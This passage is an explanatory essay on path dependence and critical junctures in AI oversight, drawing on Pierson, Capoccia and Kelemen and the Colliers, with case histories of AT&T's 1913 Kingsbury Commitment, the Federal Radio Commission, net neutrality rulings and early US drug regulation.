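# Path dependence and critical junctures in the making of AI oversight

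## What path dependence and critical junctures mean

Path dependence and critical junctures are concepts from historical institutionalism, the branch of political science that studies how the timing and order of decisions shape institutions. Path dependence is a process in which each step along one course makes it harder to switch to another. A critical juncture is a short period in which several institutional choices are open and the one made has lasting effects. Scholars developed these ideas by studying party systems, labour law and welfare states, but they also apply to any oversight regime, meaning the laws, agencies, standards and accepted practices through which a society supervises a technology and its makers. Most of the laws and agencies that oversee artificial intelligence are only a few years old, and it is not yet clear whether the first choices about them will still bind governments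 decades from now.

The US government's office for testing advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and standards and does not license products. Such an office could also be in a department with enforcement powers, or stand alone. In 2040, Congress might decide that somebody must be able to forbid the release of a dangerous model. If the office's location matters little, Congress can pass a law and move the staff. But by then the office may have hired people who prefer measurement to policing, companies may have built their testing departments around its voluntary procedures, and other countries may have copied its methods. All of them would have a reason to favor a slightly stronger version of the existing office over a regulator, and Congress might settle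 for that even if a regulator would work better.

### Rising costs of exit

Whether Congress would be stuck depends on what "path dependence" means, and writers use the term differently. In its loosest sense, it means that earlier events affect later ones, which almost no one would deny and which rules nothing out. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* finds that the term sometimes means "history matters", sometimes means lock-in (an arrangement persists because leaving it would be too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists), and sometimes refers to processes that allow several kinds of change.

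Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, adapts the idea of path dependence from economics to politics and defines it narrowly. A process is path dependent only if each move down a path makes the next move down the same path more likely, because the benefits of staying keep growing relative to the alternatives and leaving becomes harder. Economists call this increasing returns. When a country reacts against a harsh regulator by abolishing it, history has mattered, but the process is not path dependent in this narrow sense, because the early step provoked a move in the opposite direction.

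A little arithmetic shows what the narrow meaning implies. Put one red and one black ball in a very large urn. Draw a ball at random, return it, and add another ball of the same colour. Repeat until the urn is full. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. If the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n},$$

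the same as before the draw. The expected final share therefore always equals the present share. That average hides a great deal, though. From one ball of each colour, every final share of red between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Suppose someone adds five extra red balls to the urn at the start. Red now has six of the seven balls, and its expected final share rises from 50% to about 86%. Red will end up in the majority in 63 runs out of 64. Suppose instead that the person waits until the urn holds 500 red and 500 black balls before adding the five. Red then has 505 of 1,005 balls, and its expected final share rises from 50% to about 50.2%. Its chance of ending up in the majority is only about 56%.

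The economist W. Brian Arthur, from whom Pierson takes the urn example, lists four properties of such processes. They are unpredictable, since many end states are possible and nobody can tell at the outset which will come about. They are inflexible, since the same push has less effect the later it comes. They are what Arthur calls nonergodic, meaning that early accidents change the odds of everything after them and so do not cancel out the way random errors do in a large sample. And they may be inefficient, since the winning option may bring smaller benefits in the long run than one that lost. The urn does not illustrate inefficiency, because red is no better than black.

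Inefficiency is also the point economists have disputed most. S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that if people can see that an alternative is better in the long run, somebody will profit by backing it. Investors, patents and property rights should then eliminate avoidable mistakes, and a mistake that nobody could have foreseen hardly counts as inefficient. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between technologies, but it carries much less weight for institutions, because nobody can patent a well-designed agency or raise venture capital against its future benefits to the public.

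Arthur also names four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning by use, gains from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. He was describing technologies, but the economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four conditions. In the case of a licensing agency, legislators pay once to set it up, inspectors and applicants learn its procedures, foreign agencies find it convenient to match its forms, and firms that expect it to last invest accordingly, which helps it last. North added that the effects are strongest when many institutions fit together, so that replacing one means adjusting the rest.

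### Why politics is prone to it

Pierson thinks these dynamics are more common in politics than in markets, for four connected reasons.

Much of politics is collective action, where the value of an effort depends on how many others join. AI developers face this problem when they choose a safety-testing standard. A company that builds its tests around a standard that later loses has wasted the work, so each company watches the others, and a small early lead can grow. The same effect helps established organisations survive. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. Ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s, which is impressive persistence, although the other 30 had dropped below it.

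Politics involves many institutions whose rules are binding. A company that dislikes its regulator usually cannot switch to another, so it adapts by hiring compliance staff, training its lawyers and designing its products to meet the rules. After ten years of this, the company may still complain about the rules but oppose replacing them, because it has already done the work of adapting to them.

People can also use power to gain more power. For example, a new law might give established firms the seats on a board that licenses their trade. The firms can then set entry requirements that keep challengers out, and with fewer challengers there is less opposition to their holding the seats. Pierson points out that as the imbalance grows, open conflict tends to disappear, because the weaker side no longer thinks a fight is worthwhile. A lack of open conflict over regulation may therefore mean that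 people are content with the rules, or that one side won long ago.

The remaining reason is that politics is complex, which makes mistakes hard to recognize. A firm can use prices and profits to judge its decisions, but politics has no comparable measure. If an agency requires a safety test and no accident follows, the test may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger, so officials and critics can each keep their original view. Pierson argues that such views are themselves path dependent, because people accept evidence that fits what they already believe and filter out much of the rest.

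Two further features make early choices hard to undo. First, politicians have short horizons, and the burdens of reform usually come immediately while the benefits arrive under a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a Social Security shortfall in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Second, designers often make institutions hard to change on purpose. The political scientist Terry Moe observed that people who create an agency fear that their opponents will one day run it, so they restrict what it can do, which also limits what they can do with it themselves.

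Governments have an advantage over markets because they can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did when it moved the country to the metric system. Pierson considers this a modest example, since the main difficulty was getting people to switch together and switching itself was easy. In AI, a law can change a testing format in a year if companies stick to it only because the others use it, but changing it by law is much harder if they have rebuilt their organisations around it.

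These arguments give reasons to expect path dependence but do not measure how often it occurs. Pierson admits that claims about whole countries are hard to test because they involve many variables and few cases. He also holds that arrangements continue to change within limits, and that larger changes can follow once something wears down the mechanism that sustained them.

### What creates an institution and what sustains it

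That mechanism may have nothing to do with the institution's origin. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made this point in 1968 by distinguishing historical causes from constant causes. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck, 2017) puts the distinction at the centre of its guide to this kind of research. A historical cause operates once and sets off a loop that reproduces itself, while a constant cause produces a stable result only because it operates year after year.

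Suppose a factory explosion leads a parliament to create an inspectorate, which still exists forty years later. Factories may have kept exploding, in which case parliament would create the same body tomorrow if it did not exist, and its age is not evidence of path dependence. Or explosions may have stopped long ago, and the inspectorate survives because its staff, the insurers who rely on its certificates and the committee that funds it all want to keep it. Only this second history fits Stinchcombe's loop. Collier and Munck give a real example of how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. Miners and oil workers in isolated parts of Latin America struck often for decades. That might be a legacy of how the state first dealt with unions, or the isolation of the workers' camps might have kept causing strikes.

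An institution's present usefulness is therefore poor evidence of why it exists. It may have arisen by accident, or for a purpose that has since vanished, and then become locked in. Pierson advises examining its history to find out.

### Critical junctures

What one looks for, in much of this literature, is a critical juncture. The standard template comes from Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, whose 1991 book compared how eight Latin American states first gave organised labour a legal place. As Collier and Collier, in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, set out the framework, it covers the baseline, the crisis, the juncture and the legacy, together with rival explanations and the legacy's eventual end. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, present an updated version with five steps, which look like this for the Latin American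 study:

1. *Antecedent conditions*: how firmly landowners controlled rural workers, and how much influence they had in the state.
2. *Cleavage or shock*: class conflict in the cities, a new labour movement, and in several countries insurrectionary strikes.
3. *Critical juncture*: the state legalises unions and shapes them, in some countries to control workers and in others to win their support.
4. *Aftermath*: opponents contest the change, sometimes through a coup and a later return to democracy, until it either takes hold or collapses.
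5. *Legacy*: lasting ties between unions and parties, which persist through mechanisms of their own.

A shock is distinct from the critical juncture that may follow it, though people often confuse the two. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the candidate for a juncture is the remaking of American security law that came after them. Many shocks lead to no juncture; the Colliers concluded that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the politics they were studying. The release of a startling AI model, or an accident involving one, would likewise count only as a shock, the second step in the template. An episode that leaves no durable legacy was not a critical juncture, however dramatic it felt, so the label is awkward to apply to events still under way.

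Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, instead define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period is short relative to how long its effects last. A juncture is also critical for a particular institution, so the same year may be critical for one agency and uneventful for the courts.

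They also object to borrowing too much from economics. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers choose a side of the road more or less at random, and small events, such as dogs running into the road, eventually tip everyone to the left or the right. In Europe, however, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. In politics a few powerful people usually make the choice, so the historian's job is to find out who they were and what else they could have done.

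Capoccia and Kelemen call this contingency, by which they mean that other options were really available, not that the outcome was random. Historians should show this with counterfactuals that follow strict rules. The alternative must be one that decision-makers considered and only narrowly rejected, and the historian should change as little else as possible. Their model is Henry Turner's study of Germany in January 1933. Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but that a military government was a realistic alternative to Hitler, and that barely a dozen men held the decision.

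Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, a critical juncture can therefore end with nothing changed. If reformers came close and lost, the period was still critical, and Capoccia and Kelemen call it a near miss. Collier and Munck's definition conflicts with theirs on this point because it requires institutional innovation. Researchers who study only successful reforms can't compare them with near misses to see which decisions mattered.

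Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a measure of how critical a juncture was:

$$\text{criticalness}=\frac{P_1-P_0}{1-\ln P_1}\times\ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The fraction on the left is larger when the probability rises sharply and ends near certainty. It is 0.33 for a decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, but 0.05 for one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The logarithm on the right is larger when the effects last long compared with the juncture. One month in 1933 followed by twelve years of Nazi rule gives a ratio of 144 and a logarithm of about 5. A three-year juncture with three years of effects scores zero, whatever the probabilities.

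Nobody can know these probabilities, and the formula is meant to make people state what they are claiming, not to have historians calculate scores. Its best use in the article is on European law. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. The Court would probably have ruled this way eventually, because it had a standing motive to do so and a steady supply of cases. The inclusion of Article 177 in the 1958 Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions to the European Court, was therefore more critical than the rulings, even though they look like the great turning points. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. For the same reason, the procedural clauses in AI laws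 are probably worth reading carefully.

### When the outcome was likely all along

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons think that accounts like these can overstate the importance of choices made during a critical juncture. Countries differ before a shock arrives, and some of those differences, which they call critical antecedents, combine with the decisions made during the juncture to produce the long-run result. For example, two governments might face the same alarm about AI, one with a powerful internet regulator and the other with a well-developed system of product-safety law. If each assigns AI to its existing officials, ministers will remember making a choice, even though an observer who knew both countries could have guessed the result a year earlier.

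Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, accepts that prior conditions limit the options but denies that they generally determine which one is chosen. In Britain, the demand for parliamentary reform dates from the mid-eighteenth century, but reform came only in 1832, after a series of decisions in which the choices of Peel and Wellington were central. France had the social conditions for a large Catholic party, but no such party formed. Where such parties did form, neither the Church nor conservative politicians had wanted them; they resulted from the steps each took against liberal anticlericalism.

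These examples show that background conditions do not always decide an outcome, but neither the examples nor any general argument can show how often they fail to. The political scientist Thad Dunning recommends starting without a preference for either view and reconstructing each decision from the record, which seems right. Anyone who claims that a choice about AI was open then has to identify the alternative and the people who nearly chose it.

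### Change without a break

Kathleen Thelen's objection goes to the whole picture of long calm and sudden rupture. Thelen (2003), in *Comment les institutions évoluent*, the French translation of a chapter on how institutions evolve, is concerned with deep changes in the form and functions of institutions, and much change of this kind comes without any rupture. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, begin with the British House of Lords. It grew out of informal talks between the Crown and great landowners in the thirteenth century, had become a hereditary chamber at the centre of politics by the early nineteenth, and outlived the arrival of democracy. A historian looking only for its founding moment would miss most of what happened to it. The literature distinguishes four forms of gradual change:

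- *Layering*: legislators add new rules or bodies on top of old ones that stay in place.
- *Conversion*: officials or courts turn an existing rule or body to a new purpose.
- *Drift*: the world moves while the rule does not, so the rule's effect changes.
- *Displacement*: a new rule or body replaces the old one, or people route activity around it.

AI rules seem especially prone to drift. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would cover different companies each year as computation gets cheaper and methods improve, even if its text stayed the same.

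Defenders of the older approach reply that they never denied gradual change. Collier and Munck treat critical junctures as one kind of change among several and consider the criticism largely unwarranted. Capoccia goes further, conceding that if the people working within an institution can continually reinterpret it, there is little reason to study its founding in detail. Capoccia also cites a warning from Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, who study countries where governments enforce rules weakly and overturn them often. People there do not invest in the rules, so the rules remain easy to overturn. Path dependence requires people to believe in an arrangement enough to build on it. This raises a real doubt about whether it applies to AI oversight, where many of the early arrangements are voluntary or depend on one president's signature.

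### Five questions for each case

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied path dependence to AI before most of today's AI agencies existed. Stix argues that nobody can say now what governance AI will need, because experts disagree about how it will develop. Governments will respond to new developments through the institutions they already have, because using an existing body is quicker than building one when something unexpected happens. Those institutions are hard to change, so their make-up will "constrain or catalyse" later policy. Deciding not to create an institution has the same kind of effect. Stix uses a possible European AI agency as an example.

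The argument is plausible, but it rests on research into other institutions, since AI agencies had almost no record to test it against in 2021. It also leaves open whether a weak testing office would crowd out a regulator or train the people who later staff one. Only the histories of particular cases can settle that, and the same five questions apply to each case, from the telephone to the AI laws of 2026.

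1. **Was another option close to winning?** The evidence is drafts, votes and rival proposals with serious backers. Without them the outcome may have followed from conditions already in place.
2. **What raised the cost of switching?** There should be identifiable people or organisations that invested in the arrangement and would lose by its removal. Age alone is not enough.
3. **Did the choice outlive the conditions that produced it?** If the original danger, coalition or technology is still there, a constant cause may explain the survival.
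4. **Did the arrangement change without repeal?** An agency can keep its name and statute while layering, conversion or drift alters what it does.
5. **Does another explanation fit as well?** The usual rivals are antecedent conditions, a continuing need, and the plain interests of whoever holds power now.

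## Telephone and radio: a company's promise and a one-year commission

Two stopgaps shaped American communications regulation. In 1913 the telephone company AT&T sent the government a letter promising to stop buying its competitors, and in 1927 Congress created a radio commission that was supposed to finish its main work within a year. The promise lapsed in less than eight years, but AT&T's monopoly lasted until 1984. The commission never handed its powers back, and its successor still regulates American communications.

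### AT&T's letter to the Attorney General

AT&T and the local companies it controlled, together known as the Bell System, held nearly every telephone in the United States until Bell's second basic patent expired in 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then started up, and by 1907 they had half the country's telephones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. In many towns Bell and an independent ran unconnected rival exchanges, so a shopkeeper who wanted to reach everyone needed two telephones.

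Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single network that joined every subscriber, and he bought independent telephone companies to build it. By late 1913 AT&T was fighting antitrust and rate cases in almost every state, and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, was working with two congressmen on a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines. According to Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), the conflict reached a crisis when AT&T learned that the authorities would treat its planned purchases in Ohio as violations of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law.

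On 19 December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General with three promises, now called the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges. The independents' trade paper called this a gift from "Santa Claus Bell". President Wilson told the Attorney General it was gratifying that the company should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (Wilson, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

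The offer on long-distance lines was worth much less than it sounded. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95% of calls went to nearer points. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay the normal charge plus a surcharge of ten cents a call, two or three times what state commissions usually set. Bell operators had to handle the whole call over Bell lines, which shut independent long-distance companies out of the business. Independents' customers could call Bell's customers, but not the other way round.

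These terms were public from the start. The politician George Perkins objected that month that the independents would have to supply the capital and submit to Bell's employees (*Interview with George Perkins, December 1913*, Jane Addams Digital Edition, 1913). Most independents still expected to negotiate better terms. In October 1914, Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent system in Buffalo, asked for two-way connections. Kingsbury refused, and Hubbell complained to the Justice Department without success. Mueller found no sign that any sizeable independent ever used the offer.

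The letter did not require AT&T to connect with a rival in the same town, give up the companies it had already bought, or stop buying independents it did not compete with.

### From a promise to a protected monopoly

The ban on buying competitors did have some effect, though scholars disagree about how much. Mueller calls the Commitment "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly". Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, think it worked better than that, because Bell's purchases stayed low for three years afterwards. History of Computer Communications gives the yearly figures for stations, meaning customers' telephones, rounded here to the nearest thousand:

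| Year | Stations Bell bought | Stations Bell sold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1912 | 136,000 | 43,000 |
| 1913 | 19,000 | 17,000 |
| 1914 | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| 1915 | 34,000 | 15,000 |
| 1916 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 1917 | 132,000 | 10,000 |
| 1918 | 104,000 | 112,000 |

The big fall in AT&T's acquisitions came in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote the letter. In August 1912 the previous Attorney General had asked AT&T to hold off on pending deals until after the presidential election, and Vail had agreed. The Commitment seems to have prolonged a pause already under way.

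The Justice Department soon began making exceptions. In September 1914 it approved a purchase in Spokane, Washington, and announced that the Commitment did not prevent a community from choosing to have one telephone system. A committee of independents then proposed letting Bell buy a competitor if it gave up as many telephones elsewhere, and the department had accepted this by 1917. In western New York, for example, Bell took Buffalo and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Swaps like this barely changed Bell's national share, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of company.

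Voters often supported mergers between competing telephone companies. Kentucky's constitution banned them, but in 1917 63% of those voting approved an exemption. Across the country, the number of places with competing exchanges fell from 1,864 at the time of the letter to about 1,450 in early 1918 and 1,000 after the war.

In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. Both Bell and the independents supported it. The commission, which mainly regulated railroads, approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that came before it by 1934. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939.

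The Communications Act of 1934 then moved telephone regulation to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and kept a procedure for approving mergers. It treated telephone companies as utilities that needed supervision, and did not try to restore competition between them. From the 1950s, and especially in the late 1960s and 1970s, regulators used the monopoly to keep local service cheap by having long-distance callers overpay. Competition in long distance therefore threatened to raise local rates for millions of people, which gave those people a reason to side with AT&T.

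Microwave links made competition possible anyway. American Heritage explains that they let a company carry long-distance calls without duplicating AT&T's wires, but regulatory barriers remained. In 1969 the FCC let a small company, MCI, into the business. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, the two sides settled in 1982, and AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984. *The Limits of Market Organization* describes the result as competition in long distance but continued monopoly in local service. Congress did not restructure the rules until 1996. Huber argued in 1993 that the settlement had misjudged both markets and that the local monopoly was already finished, though regulators and antitrust lawyers still believed in it.

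### Would telephones have become a monopoly anyway?

Perhaps none of these decisions mattered much. A telephone becomes more useful as more people join its network, so new customers tend to choose the larger network, which then grows further. On this view, network economics would have produced a monopoly whatever officials did in 1913.

Buffalo fits this account well. Bell had almost three times as many subscribers there as Hubbell's company. Hubbell advertised local control and lower rates, and installed automatic switching, which made service fast and efficient, but customers kept leaving. In Jamestown, where Hubbell's company was larger than Bell, its lead was growing. By 1916 Hubbell, long a leading defender of competition, had concluded that the public wanted a single system.

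But the same evidence does not explain why AT&T ended up with most of the country. Nearly all calls were local, so customers cared most about which company was larger in their own area. That favours a single company in each area, but Buffalo and Jamestown could have been served by different companies. Independents were ahead in much of the Midwest and could have connected their systems with one another.

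AT&T's size did not make its service cheaper either. Janson and Yoo show that in 1916 larger telephone companies generally had higher operating costs per telephone. An operator at a manual switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more switchboards and expensive trunk lines between them.

Janson and Yoo put much of the blame on the federal government. For a year from the summer of 1918, Burleson's Post Office ran the telephone system as a war measure and pushed competing companies to merge. The figures above support only part of this. Bell's purchases had already jumped in 1917, which Janson and Yoo attribute to independents that wanted to sell, and in 1918 Bell sold more telephones than it bought. The takeover may help explain why so many towns lost their second exchange, but it does not explain Bell's growing share of the national market well.

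State regulators also blocked competition that the market would have supported. In 1912 Ohio's utility commission refused to let a company build a telephone system in the village of New Washington, even though it offered lower rates than the existing company and had the village government's support. Thierer (1994) argues in *Unnatural Monopoly* that government action built Bell's position, after which no competitor could match it until the 1980s.

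It seems likely that most towns were heading towards a single local network, and that public policy did much to decide who would own it and whether anybody could challenge the owner. The network explanation is strong for Buffalo in 1916, but it is weak for long-distance service after microwave links arrived.

### A radio commission for one year

Radio regulation began with the Radio Act of 1912, a law written mainly for ships. It required stations to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but Congress had not anticipated broadcasting. By the mid-1920s there were more stations than the airwaves could carry without interference, and the courts had ruled several times that the Secretary had to keep issuing licences even when the band was full, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Radio Commission*.

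Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, relied on agreement instead. Between 1922 and 1925 he held four national conferences where broadcasters, manufacturers and officials discussed how to share the airwaves. The department assigned frequencies and hours on that basis, and in 1925 it stopped issuing new licences. Anyone who wanted a station then had to buy one, which suited newspapers and other businesses better than churches, colleges or unions.

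For years this had depended on broadcasters' cooperation. Zenith, a radio manufacturer with a Chicago station, was unhappy with the few hours it had and moved to a frequency reserved for Canada. The government took Zenith to court and lost in 1926, because the 1912 Act did not give the Secretary the power to impose such limits. It was clear from that July that the department could not allocate frequencies, withhold licences or regulate stations' power and hours, according to an official report quoted in the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*.

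Congress was already considering two replacements. The House had passed a bill by Wallace White that gave the licensing power to Hoover's department, and the Senate had passed one by Clarence Dill that gave it to an independent commission. White eventually offered a compromise in which a Federal Radio Commission would issue licences for a year, after which the department would take over and the commission would mostly hear appeals.

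Dill agreed, provided that all existing licences expired and the commission issued the new ones. Decades later he recalled being certain that the commission would prove too valuable for Congress to remove its powers. He may have remembered the plan as cleverer than it was, but his condition would certainly have helped it. Other observers expected the time limit to hold. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*, the lawyer W. Jefferson Davis predicted in 1927 that after its first year the commission would "probably function only occasionally".

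The commission's year ended in mid-March 1928 with its work unfinished. Congress extended the commission's powers to 16 March 1929, but did so almost two weeks late, on 28 March (U.S. Congress, 1928). As the new deadline approached, two of the five commissioners resigned, and in February 1929 a Senate committee held hearings on a bill to add another year (Library of Congress, 2016). Congress extended the powers again, and by 1930 it had made them permanent. In 1934 it replaced the commission with the FCC, which took over both radio licensing and telephone regulation.

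Congress therefore never really used the deadline to decide whether the commission should exist. Each time, the alternative to an extension was to transfer the country's radio licences to another department in the middle of a reorganisation. Most members could vote for a little more time without deciding that they wanted a permanent commission. A sunset clause, which ends a law or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, does little if nobody has prepared for that date.

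### Old categories for the internet

The 1934 Act brought the older legal idea of a common carrier into communications. A common carrier is a business, such as a railroad, that must serve the public at reasonable rates and without unfair discrimination. Title II of the Act imposed these duties on telephone companies and required them to let other carriers connect to their networks. Services outside Title II face much lighter regulation.

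Once computer users began sending data over telephone lines, the FCC had to decide how much of the resulting business was common carriage. In 1966 it began a series of proceedings on the question, called the Computer Inquiries. In 1980 it distinguished "basic" services, which only move information, from "enhanced" services, which also process or store it. The FCC regulated basic services as common carriage and left enhanced ones largely unregulated.

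Congress put a similar distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. As the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) explains, a "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, while an "information service" offers a capability for storing, processing or retrieving information. Of the two, only the provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier. The Act has no third category for broadband, which arguably fits both definitions. It carries a customer's data to and from a website and lets the customer retrieve and use information.

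The choice matters because of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down websites for their own commercial or other reasons. The FCC first adopted it as voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. A court rejected that attempt in 2010. The FCC then wrote binding rules, which the court also rejected in 2014 because the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers.

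In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service. It had to put broadband in this category, which was built for railroads and telephones, to stop providers from slowing down video sites. When it returned to this approach in 2024, it waived most of the category's rules under Title II, including rate regulation, because it considered them unnecessary.

| FCC decision | Category for broadband | What the courts did |
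|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable internet) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

Courts could approve opposite readings of the same words because, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. The Sixth Circuit then interpreted the statute for itself and held that broadband is an information service. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband service unless Congress acts.

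The ruling left state net neutrality laws in effect, and the argument has since moved to the states. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported that a cable industry group argued in September 2026 that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband rates. In November California accepted $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but maintained that it could still enforce its net neutrality law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. Bode (2026), in *Net neutrality stories*, calls net neutrality "dead as a doornail", which is fair for the federal rules but premature for California.

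### The five questions

For radio, another option clearly came close to winning, since the House had passed a bill that left licensing with the Commerce Department. For telephones, the best candidate is public ownership. Representative David Lewis introduced a resolution on it the day after Kingsbury's letter, but a meeting with President Wilson later that month left Burleson reluctant to press the issue. The Post Office got control of the telephones in 1918 and raised rates, which was so unpopular that Congress returned the system to its owners in 1919. Public ownership was therefore a real alternative, though probably more than one decision away in 1913.

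The difficulty of switching grew most for telephones. Independents that had swapped territory with Bell now had local monopolies of their own to protect, and households later came to depend on cheap local service. Radio stations likewise had licences and equipment tied to the frequencies the commission had assigned them. Few companies had time to build their businesses around net neutrality, because broadband was under Title II for only about three years before 2024. The statutory categories lasted, but each change of administration reversed the policy, so this is not path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense.

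These arrangements also differ in whether they outlived their original conditions. AT&T's monopoly survived for fifteen years after the FCC let a microwave competitor into long distance, which is good evidence of lock-in. The survival of radio licensing is weaker evidence, because stations would still interfere with one another without it. Licensing by an independent commission does need a historical explanation, because Congress had planned to return the job to the Commerce Department.

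All three arrangements changed without repeal. The Justice Department converted the telephone company's promise to preserve competition into a system for dividing up territory four years before Congress ended the promise. Congress kept postponing the radio commission's deadline until the temporary body became permanent. Common carriage drifted as computers and then the internet changed what travelled over the wires, and after 2015 the FCC tried to convert it into a tool for net neutrality.

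Other factors explain parts of each history. Network economics explains much of the local telephone monopoly, and interference explains the need to license radio. Control of the FCC explains the timing of the net neutrality reversals better than anything in the 1934 Act. Cherry adds that U.S. and Canadian telecommunications policy has diverged even though the two countries' laws have similar histories. An inherited category can narrow a government's choices without determining which one it makes.

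## Medicines: how pre-market approval was built and copied

Congress gave the radio commission its licensing power in one law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, took more than half a century to acquire its power, mainly through laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962. The usual account, that Congress responded to deaths, largely explains when it acted in 1938 and 1962, but explains less of what it enacted, because officials had wanted much of it for years and were already doing some of it by 1962.

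### The 1906 Act and its gaps

By 1900 patent medicines made up 72% of American drug sales, and sellers promoted inert products as heavily as active ones. The FDA historian Suzanne Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the American Medical Association (AMA) asked for federal evaluation of new medical products and failed to get it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a 1902 law had already set up something like government approval for vaccines. The AMA started its own voluntary scheme in 1905. Companies paid to have their drugs evaluated, and only drugs with the AMA's seal could be advertised in its journal. The scheme lasted until 1955, but the AMA could not stop anyone from selling a drug without the seal.

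The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner in the Department of Agriculture, seize adulterated or misbranded drugs that had crossed state lines. Makers had to name any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label, and many stopped using them. Harvey Wiley, the chemist behind the law, expected most offenders to comply once someone explained the violation, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*. Penalties could be as small as the $20 fine Clark Stanley paid after the bureau found in 1916 that his snake-oil liniment contained mainly mineral oil, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

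The law was weakest against false promises of a cure. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer", that the Act covered only false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity. Congress banned false therapeutic claims in 1912, but only if the seller intended to defraud. That condition protected Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made with milk sugar and horsetail, which some diabetics took instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, the seller presented grateful letters from customers as proof of good faith. Officials matched letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

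### The elixir and the 1938 Act

After Franklin Roosevelt's election, the FDA asked for a new law that would ban false therapeutic claims, control advertising and confirm its right to inspect factories, according to FDA's *Part II*. Congressional committees held hearings on such bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but no law followed.

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for strep throat, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the company checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates. More than 100 people died. The FDA sent out its whole field force to recover the rest of the drug, but it could legally do so only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

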